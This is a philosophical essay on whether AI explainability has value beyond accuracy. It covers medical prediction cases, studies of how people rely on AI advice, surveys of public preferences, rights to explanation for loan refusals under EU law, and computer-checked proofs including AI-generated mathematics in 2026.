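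A well-known case tests both London's and Krishnan's positions. Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The hospital records showed this pattern because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Using the predictions to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

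London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed care. He thinks the case shows how important it is to restrict a system to the task it was tested on.

He is right about where the error lies, but a hospital still has to notice the error before making it. Checking the network against more old records wouldn't help, since asthmatic patients did survive more often in those records. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice would reveal the problem, but possibly only after some patients had died. Someone who could read the model would see the odd result for asthma beforehand and ask about it. That is a strong reason to want an interpretable model, but it concerns only safety.

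Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make a similar point in reply to London with an example from outside medicine. A program distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would have passed any test that used similar photographs, then failed on a wolf in a green field. The example shows that two systems with equal scores may differ in how well they will do elsewhere, so in the equal-performance comparison we have to stipulate that they would do equally well there too. It doesn't show how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately chose training photographs with this flaw to see whether people would notice.

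### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, accepts that medicine has long used unexplained treatments, but he worries about taking answers first and leaving explanations for later. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he calls this "intellectual debt". Like financial debt, it can be sensible to take on, because patients in pain shouldn't have to wait for a theory, but the problems it causes can grow as more people rely on unexplained answers.

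Zittrain dates the convincing explanation of aspirin to 1995, 24 years after Vane discovered what the drug does in the body. That year, researchers published the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables and showed how the drug blocks it. How long an intellectual debt lasts therefore depends on how deep an explanation one wants.

The disadvantage of not knowing how a drug works is clearest when patients take several drugs. If doctors know how two drugs work, they can often predict that the drugs will interfere with each other. If they don't, someone has to test the combination or wait for a patient to become ill. Shah's 4,900 drugs make about 12 million possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Nobody could run a trial for each pair, but an explanation of how one drug works is useful for every combination that includes it.

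Zittrain expects something similar when AI systems begin to use one another's results. His example is a pair of simple programs that priced a second-hand biology book on Amazon. One seller's program kept its price slightly below the other seller's, while the other's kept its price about a quarter above the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they pushed the price above a million dollars. People could work out what had happened because the rules were so simple. Hospitals might find it much harder to trace an error if one opaque system read a scan, another ranked the urgency of the case and a third recommended a treatment.

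Zittrain also worries that if unexplained answers are good enough, universities and companies will put less money into finding explanations. Some answers would then never be explained, and people would become worse at finding out why things happen. Part of this worry may be principled, since he dislikes the prospect of a world in which people no longer see causes and effects and depend on machines to tell them what to do. But his comparison of unexplained answers to debt is a practical one. A debt that will never fall due and never prevent further borrowing costs the borrower nothing. Likewise, if two systems will always give the same results, alone and in combination with others, the comparison gives no reason to mind that one of them is unexplained.

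Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, come closer to stating a principle. They call the comparison between AI and drugs misguided, partly because medicine already demands different amounts of understanding for different tools. A patient can take a pill without training, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because operating it requires knowing how it can go wrong. They also argue that tolerating unexplained treatments now doesn't make it desirable to continue. They think people should arguably try to understand why treatments work, and should build transparency into a tool whenever the drawbacks are tolerable.

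Someone who believed that understanding has final value could say this. But the reasons they give are about preventing failures, finding biased results and discarding implausible models before anyone pays for an expensive trial. Their claim that we should want to understand treatments may rest only on these benefits, and they don't say whether they would still make it if the benefits were gone.

### When an accurate system doesn't improve decisions

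London's calculation assumes that a more accurate system leads to more accurate diagnoses. But in most hospitals, the system advises a doctor, who then decides. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients benefit only if doctors respond well to the advice, and that doctors may respond better to a system they understand.

Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it outperform them. People are most likely to do this when they are experts in the field, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque. If doctors ignored the opaque mole system in half of the cases where it disagreed with them, many of the melanomas it caught would go untreated. A less accurate system whose advice doctors followed could save more lives. Hatherley and colleagues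 borrow London's phrase to say that preferring accurate but opaque systems may itself be a lethal prejudice.

They argue that developers should take account of doctors' preferences even if those preferences are irrational, because an unused system helps no one. They also think the preferences can be reasonable. Some pathologists in a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. The program didn't have to be very accurate for that job, but a pathologist would benefit from knowing why it had picked out a particular area.

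Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds evidence for this argument. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, then tries to show that people who care about outcomes should still want explanations. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on how people use advice from AI.

In one study, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their minds. They earned more for each correct answer. According to Buijsman, they were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

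Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation. The system was right about 30 percentage points more often than the participants, who took its advice in 28% of disagreements. If they had picked those 28% at random, they would have closed 28% of the gap and reached about 64%. They scored lower, so either they tended to take the system's advice when it was wrong, or the reviews they saw were harder for it than the ones on which it scored 86%. In the first case, people needed help telling good advice from bad, which an explanation might provide. In the second, the experiment is weaker evidence of what happens when people use a system that is 86% accurate.

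People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applicants with AI help. As Buijsman reports it, recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Those with the better system spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. Experienced recruiters did especially well with the poorer system, apparently because they kept thinking for themselves, but their experience made them do worse with the better one.

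Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem, because it changes their trust only a little. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. When participants later saw how well the system actually performed, they adjusted in the right direction, but again not by much.

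None of these studies tested doctors diagnosing patients. People judging online hotel reviews have little at stake, and recruiters seldom find out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. But the studies show that one can't calculate the number of missed melanomas from a system's accuracy alone. London would presumably agree, since he wants trials that measure how patients fare. A trial that includes the doctors who will use the system will record their mistakes as well as the system's.

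Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation seem to make little difference. People's decisions hardly improved when researchers showed them scores for how much each feature contributed to a result, or told them what change would have produced a different one. He points out that these people also became no better at predicting what the system would do. He concludes that they hadn't gained any understanding, so we can't learn from these studies what understanding would achieve. That is a fair reading, but it leaves his central claim without much direct evidence.

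A few studies of explanations have had encouraging results. In a study by Spatola (2024), a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles, giving some only answers and others answers with explanations. People who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more. When it later became less accurate, they kept relying on it as much as before and did badly. In two other studies, explanations designed to make the system's answers easy to check reduced excessive trust.

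Explanations can also make people more likely to trust a model when it is wrong. In experiments by Microsoft researchers, which Stanford HAI describes, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model whose calculations only some of them could see. The model made obvious mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the calculations were more likely to accept these mistakes. Shah suggests that an opaque model may keep people on their guard. Perhaps seeing the calculations made people feel that they understood the model, just as knowing that scientists understand a phenomenon makes people feel they understand it too.

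Buijsman therefore recommends changing what doctors use opaque systems for. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of giving a yes-or-no diagnosis. The doctor decides from the test results and can explain the decision without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system independently examined each set of images, a job normally done by two radiologists. If either flagged something, the woman went for further tests. This found more cancers and saved radiologists' time. Nobody had to decide how far to trust the AI on whether a woman had cancer, because it was used only to send women for tests.

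These arrangements let people explain the decision while the system stays opaque. They suit Buijsman's practical aims and his concern that patients should be able to challenge decisions. That concern belongs with arguments about the respect owed to people whom such systems assess. But the arrangements would disappoint someone who wanted to understand the system for its own sake, because they don't require anyone to know why it flagged a particular image.

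Buijsman acknowledges that his practical argument has a limit. If an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to replace it with a less accurate one they can explain. The argument by Hatherley and colleagues has the same limit, because the gap they describe between accuracy and health closes once doctors learn to use opaque systems well. Both replies correct London's estimate of what accuracy achieves without changing his standard for judging systems.

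### What the public prefers

Philosophers who say that understanding is valuable in itself often appeal to what people would choose. Several research groups have asked the public to choose between accurate AI and AI whose decisions are explained, and the answers depend a good deal on how the question was asked.

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in Britain, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The 18 members of each jury met for five days and considered three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well people could explain them. They voted on which system they would want in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applications, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

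Jurors favoured accuracy over explanation for the two health decisions, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for the other two. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with London on much else, acknowledge that this result seems to support his claim about what patients care about. The jurors' reasons were mostly practical. Those who wanted explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that they made bias easier to find and correct. An explanation can help a rejected applicant prepare for the next application, but a patient having a stroke needs the right treatment quickly.

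Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Across seven studies covering various uses of AI, 2,475 people who were not AI experts considered explanations more important when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when getting an explanation meant giving up accuracy, they put accuracy first under these same conditions. When a decision matters more, people want both more, but their desire for accuracy seems to grow faster.

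A Danish survey seems to point the other way. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 respondents to make 12 choices each between imaginary systems. The systems varied in six respects, including their accuracy, the explanation they gave and who had the final responsibility for decisions. The researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature mattered.

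Respondents gave the most weight to a doctor having final responsibility (46.8% of the total), followed by explanation (27.3%) and whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination (14.8%). Accuracy and the two remaining features together made up about 11%.

In a survey like the Danish one, how much a feature seems to matter depends on the range of options the researchers offer. If even the least accurate imaginary system is fairly accurate, people can choose on other grounds, and accuracy will seem unimportant. The survey therefore doesn't show that Danes care more about explanations than about correct diagnoses. The British jurors chose between systems for which more explanation meant less accuracy, so they had to weigh one against the other directly.

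The Danish design does help with the question of final value. It varied the features separately, so the researchers could estimate how much an explanation added to a system's appeal when its accuracy stayed the same, and it added a lot. Nussberger and colleagues likewise found that people valued explanations whether the system was more or less accurate. So there is good evidence that people want an explanation even when accuracy is equal.

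But the equal-performance comparison requires the two systems to be equal in much more than accuracy. Respondents who chose the explained system may have expected it to be safer, fairer or more reassuring, and none of the surveys ruled out these practical reasons. To rule them out, researchers would have to tell people that the two systems were equal in all such respects, and then ask how much longer they would wait for an appointment at a hospital that used the explained one.

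## Explanations owed to people judged by automated systems

The British jurors who wanted explanations for hiring decisions had mostly practical reasons. But many people also feel that whoever turns them down owes them an explanation, whether or not they could use it. That feeling is easiest to test in a case where the explanation would be useless.

Suppose Ana asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's scoring system, a neural network, estimates a 30% chance that she will default. The bank earns €1,000 on a loan like hers if the customer repays it and loses €5,000 if the customer defaults, so lending to her would lose it €800 on average (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 5,000 = −800). The bank refuses her. The score is accurate, because three in ten of the applicants who receive it would default. Auditors have found no discrimination, no appeal would succeed, and Ana will never apply for another loan. Nobody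 at the bank, or at the company that built the system, can tell her why her score was 30%. Has the bank wronged her?

The refusal is correct even though Ana would probably have repaid, as seven in ten people with her score would. She might well want to know why she got that score.

### Three arguments from dehumanisation

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations serve fairness, trust and accountability, but argues that they are also valuable in themselves because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. He calls this value intrinsic, using the word loosely to mean final value. He offers three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and considers each compelling on its own. One can develop each argument in several ways, and Ana's case shows what they would have to establish.

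An argument from participation could start from the idea that people should take part in decisions about themselves. Ana can't discuss the refusal without knowing the grounds for it, so on this version explanation is part of participating. She could be owed an explanation even if the refusal is correct and final. A court lets a defendant hear the evidence against him even when he is plainly guilty, and most people would think it wronged him if it didn't.

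An argument from knowledge would be that it is good for people to know why important things happen to them. But Wrenn raises the possibility that truth has only tiny value for its own sake, and the same may be true of this knowledge. The argument also doesn't explain why the bank should be the one to supply the knowledge. Ana may not know why her parents' marriage failed either, and that ignorance doesn't dehumanise her.

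Actualisation, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, means developing one's capacities. People can weigh reasons and make plans, but they have less opportunity to do either when they receive verdicts without reasons. Explanation is then a means to becoming a certain sort of person, as in Khalili's argument about character. A single letter from a bank would hardly limit Ana's development, so the argument is more convincing for a society in which employers, landlords and banks all decide without giving reasons.

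### Explanation as part of respect

Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, attributes a related view to the philosopher Seth Lazar. If I make a decision that affects you and refuse to explain it, I may be denying your standing as my moral equal. Explaining the decision would then be part of respecting you, just as apologising is part of making amends rather than a way to bring them about later. This kind of value remains even when two systems perform equally well, since two banks could make exactly the same loans while only one of them treated its customers with respect.

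Robinson doubts that this applies to banks. Showing someone this kind of respect requires recognising them as an equal and acting for that reason, which he thinks organisations can't do because they have no mental states. The view fits a colleague who won't explain her behaviour better than it fits a lender. He thinks people dealing with large institutions need explanations mainly so they can challenge decisions and improve their chances, and that existing methods can usually provide these explanations. He makes exceptions for criminal sentencing and end-of-life care, where he thinks AI can't give the kind of explanation people need.

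But people run banks, and some manager chose a scoring system that would leave applicants without reasons. That choice could be disrespectful even if the bank itself has no mind. The bank's staff are unable to explain the score, rather than unwilling, so a clerk who tells Ana everything they know is not snubbing her. If anyone has wronged Ana, it is whoever decided to judge people by a method that nobody can explain.

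Robinson gives another reason to value explanations apart from their usefulness. They show whether someone acted for the right kind of reasons. A sexist manager does something wrong even if he happens to hire the best candidate. But here the explanation matters only as evidence of whether the reasons were good, and an auditor who could establish this in some other way would do just as well.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

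In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he is executed a year later, still not knowing it. He could not have followed the rules or contested the verdict. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the story to introduce what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to tell rule-makers what their interests are, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

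She argues that this interest supports a right to explanation if the interest is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and providing them isn't too burdensome. The right applies to institutions that have power over people and can't realistically be avoided. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. used to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain its ratings, and Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

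Audits and appeals might protect people well enough without explanations. *No right to an explanation* denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including for a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh answers the point about audits with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of a "red" score unless someone told them why the employer thought it relevant.

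An explanation can be useful without covering the details of a particular case. The algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. Vredenburgh reports that publicising the method allowed people to correct mistaken debts even if they didn't know exactly how the government had calculated theirs.

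Vredenburgh calls explanations "necessary means" of protecting self-advocacy, so she isn't claiming that they are valuable in themselves. But their purpose is fair and legitimate treatment rather than more accurate scores, and the kind of trial London recommends would not detect their absence. This makes her argument harder to classify than most practical ones. If Ana will never appeal or apply again, an explanation won't help her do anything. Yet the bank still has power over its applicants under rules they can't know, and on her account that is unfair even to the applicants it refuses correctly.

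### The loan officer's duty

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) base their argument on a duty instead of a right. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a moral duty must have the same authority over everyone involved. If Ana demands that a loan officer judge her application on its merits, she must accept that the officer could demand the same of her if they changed places. Brand and Nannini call this reciprocity. An AI system can't reciprocate because it could never be the one applying for a loan.

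The duty therefore remains with the officer, who needs explanations to fulfil it. If she endorses a score without knowing what supports it, the only reason she can give Ana is the AI's output. Brand and Nannini think she then acts as an instrument of the system, and that her decision is effectively arbitrary. If she knew which facts influenced the score, she could consider whether they were good reasons, and adopt them as her own or reject them. Brand and Nannini describe the value of explainable AI as instrumental because it helps the officer act as a responsible agent, which keeps her relationship with Ana reciprocal.

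"Arbitrary" seems too strong for Ana's case. The officer can say that three in ten people with this score default, and that the bank would lose money by lending to them. A reliabilist would call that a good reason, and the officer could accept it herself if she were the applicant. But she can't connect the refusal to anything in Ana's life.

Existing explanation methods may not give the officer what Brand and Nannini want her to have. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that these methods can't reveal a system's reasons, because a network has no concerns or beliefs that would make a decision seem right to it. He thinks their results are better seen as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. The officer might learn that a recent change of address raised Ana's estimated risk without learning why that should count against her. The officer could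 still treat a fact as a reason if it was a good one, such as a large debt, but she would be supplying the justification herself.

### A human justification for an opaque tool

If people have to supply the justification anyway, perhaps the tool can stay opaque, and Vredenburgh accepts this for many decisions. She would let an institution decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions by simpler rules that roughly match it. She notes that officials already rely on rules of thumb when the written rules don't settle a case. She would also give people free experts to consult. Caseworkers in Indiana filled this role before the state tried to automate its welfare process, and could tell a claimant which signature was missing.

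Suppose a bank finds that its network agrees, for 95 of every 100 applicants, with the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their yearly income". It can give those 95 people an explanation that at least fits the decision. Ana is one of the other five, because the network refused her even though her debts are only 30% of her income. These five people have the most reason to ask for an explanation, and they are also the reason for having the network, since the bank could have decided the other 95 cases with the rule alone.

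Vredenburgh warns that simple rules may give people an illusion of understanding. When a decision has high stakes and distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to meet the criteria. American law treats credit as an entitlement in this sense, and lenders must give the "principal reasons" for every refusal. A rejection by one employer usually matters less, and the law requires a justification only when there is evidence of discrimination. For example, if an employer hires half of its male applicants, hiring 40% or fewer of its female applicants would count as evidence of discrimination.

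The bank could instead use the network only to choose which applications need a closer look, and have an officer decide after examining Ana's income and debts. Buijsman recommends similar arrangements because of their outcomes, but they would also allow the bank to tell Ana its real reasons. This works only if the officer is willing to lend to people with bad scores. If the officer refuses whenever the score is bad, and then searches the file for something to put in the letter, the letter doesn't give Ana the real reason.

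### Decisions that nobody can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether people can check the output independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, so Robbins sees no ethical need for the program's reasons. Similarly, people can judge a strange chess move by whether it leads to a win. But nobody can verify that a hiring program chose the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have been better and because reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good. Robbins treats loan refusals the same way.

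The division isn't sharp. Doctors biopsy the moles that a program flags, but they don't usually cut out the ones it calls harmless. Similarly, a bank finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. In both cases the unchecked answers are the ones that can hurt the person concerned. Ana's refusal is correct by stipulation, but a bank can't confirm that its refusals are correct unless it lends to some people it expects to default.

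Robbins doesn't think existing explanation methods would help with loans. He compares them to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Such a method might indicate that race played no part in a score when the network had relied on a combination of other facts that stands in for race. He recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to interpret the results.

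This is mainly an argument about control, and it would lose its force if someone could guarantee that the network's answers were sound. But Robbins also says that when people choose the best candidate for a job, the considerations they use are what we evaluate. If so, two hiring systems aren't equally good just because they pick the same people, since choosing for defensible reasons is part of doing the job well. The equal-performance comparison assumes that we can assess a system's results without looking at its reasons, which is possible for predictions of loan defaults but perhaps not for judgments of merit.

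### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that computers make alone and that significantly affect people. Someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this phrase means.

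The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the score the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert the Vienna court consulted thought she should receive more information, including the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor.

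The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people could not readily understand either. A company that claims to be protecting a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

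The Court of Justice of the European Union based its ruling on practical grounds, saying that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Ana would have this right even though the bank's decision was correct. That is reasonable, because people seldom know whether a decision is correct until they have seen the reasons for it.

The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different data. A bank could run Ana's application again with debts of €6,000 instead of €9,000, and tell her whether she would have got the loan. Its staff wouldn't need to understand the network to do this, so if a court accepted such an answer, the bank could comply with the law without making the network any easier to understand.

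Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It applies to certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and allows a person seriously affected by a decision to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. It was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is less certain that the postponement covers it.

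### The person judged and the person who relies on the tool

Neither Ana nor the loan officer can explain the bank's system, but only Ana has a claim to an explanation as the person it judged. The bank chose the system, can study its record and can stop using it, while Ana had no say in the choice. She could agree that the system is reliable and still ask what about her led to the refusal. The officer's curiosity about the system is more like a tram passenger's curiosity about motors, and nobody wrongs her by leaving it unsatisfied, unless her employer expects her to answer for decisions she can't explain.

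Arguments from respect and participation therefore support explanations when people use tools to judge other people, but they give no reason to understand a jet engine or a weather forecast. Even in Ana's case, they require only the true reasons for the decision, which may be much less than an understanding of the network. If the bank can tell her which facts counted against her and why they matter, it's hard to see how the network's opacity wrongs her further. She has a real complaint if the bank can tell her nothing, though a smaller one than if it had refused her by mistake.

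Meeting one person's need for an explanation may not meet the other's. The bank could give Ana a full and honest reason for its decision while the officer still doesn't understand the network. Or an engineer could work out exactly how the network produces its scores and explain this to the officer, while the bank never answers Ana's letter.

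## Proofs and predictions that no one understands

A bank can never be certain that its scoring system will be right about the next applicant, so people who want the system explained may only want protection against mistakes. Mathematics comes closer than any other subject to removing this worry. A theorem with a correct proof will never turn out to be false, and a computer can now check a proof so carefully that nobody has a serious reason to doubt it. Suppose two proofs of the same theorem have both passed such a check, but people can understand only one of them. If mathematicians feel that the other proof lacks something, they want something other than certainty.

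### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours. He wondered whether four would be enough for any map. (Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbours.) In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four are always enough, in the first famous proof to depend on a computer.

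If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one, with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken showed that no such map exists by finding a list of small groups of countries, called configurations. The list is unavoidable, meaning that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. Each configuration is also reducible, meaning that the map could not contain it.

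The simplest reducible configuration is a country with three neighbours. If the smallest map that needs five colours had one, we could shrink that country to nothing and colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing country, so the original map would not have needed five. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that also handled countries with four and five neighbours, by swapping colours. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so the proof seemed to settle the question, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five.

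Appel and Haken replaced that case with many larger configurations. To show that their list was unavoidable, they gave each country a charge equal to 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map, the charges always add up to 12. For example, each of a cube's six faces has four neighbours and therefore a charge of 2, which makes 12 in total. They then moved charge between countries by fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so at least one country must finish with a positive charge. They showed that a country can finish with a positive charge only near one of the configurations on the list.

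The computer checked that the configurations were reducible. Each one sits inside a ring of other countries, and the program worked through colourings of the ring, looking for ways to rearrange the colours so that the countries inside could be coloured with the same four. The largest rings had 14 countries, and a ring of that size has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Appel and Haken's first list had more than 1,800 configurations, which they later cut to 1,482. The checking took over a thousand hours of computer time.

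Mathematicians had two complaints. Some disliked taking the result on trust, since nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand and the part for human readers ran to hundreds of pages. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1986) argued that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and that relying on a computer run brought something like an experiment into mathematics. Other mathematicians minded that the proof taught them so little, and Paul Halmos complained that it amounted to relying on an oracle.

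Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof, gave up, and published a simpler one by the same method in 1997. It needed 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, down from more than 300 rules. It also led to a faster procedure for colouring maps. Doubling the number of countries could multiply the time by 16 under the old procedure, but only by 4 under the new one. People still couldn't check the configurations by hand.

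In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, finished putting the whole proof of the four-colour theorem into Coq, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. They included both the parts written by people and the parts done by computer. A sceptic now has to examine only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the small core of Coq that does the checking. We therefore have better grounds for believing this theorem than for believing most theorems in journals.

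That answers the complaint about trust, but not the one about learning so little. Maps on other surfaces show what is missing. On a doughnut, some maps need seven colours. On a surface with g holes, the largest number that any map needs is the whole-number part of:

(7 + √(1 + 48g)) ÷ 2

The formula gives 7 for one hole and 4 for none. Four is the right answer for ordinary maps, but the argument behind the formula works only if there is at least one hole. For ordinary maps, mathematicians instead have hundreds of cases that all happen to come out right. Someone could read every case and still wonder why the formula holds for ordinary maps too.

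### Thurston and the aim of mathematics

The geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In his view, people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. This slightly understates the doubts that some mathematicians had in the 1970s. Since Gonthier's work, though, the controversy has been almost entirely about the wish to understand.

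Thurston thinks mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they add to a stock of theorems. He describes beginners who program a computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that the list isn't what they wanted. He also lists ways to think of the derivative in calculus: as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and the straight line that best fits a curve near a point. A student who has mastered one of these still gains something from the next, but the differences between them start to disappear once someone translates them all into formal definitions.

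*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, citing as an example a famous result of Thurston's whose full proof he never published. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they object that he had steered the discussion away from labelling results honestly and getting proofs into the written record. A formal proof gives Jaffe and Quinn almost everything they asked for, but Thurston could reasonably say that it hardly begins the work of helping people understand the mathematics.

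Even if Thurston is right that mathematicians aim at understanding, they may want it for the sake of something else. The usual practical reply is that they need to understand one theorem to prove the next. The history of mathematics offers plenty of support for this. Appel and Haken's way of moving charge around a map, for instance, has helped mathematicians prove many other results about networks of points and lines. Thurston would not have disagreed. Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"* quotes Evelyn Lamb, who wrote that he thought human understanding gave mathematics both its usefulness and its beauty.

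The practical reply assumes that people will be the ones who prove the next theorem. In 1994 nobody had much reason to question that.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

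About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, much as Coq does. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but people have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results.

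Checking has been slow since then. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he worries about serious errors in the half or more that have no formal proof.

Readers disagreed about how much the manuscripts were worth. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard was delighted and spoke of a new era. OpenAI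 described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

Earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had released a solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can be confident of the answer because of one proof while they struggle to read the other.

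The clearest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Volunteers had checked the proof with several independent programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

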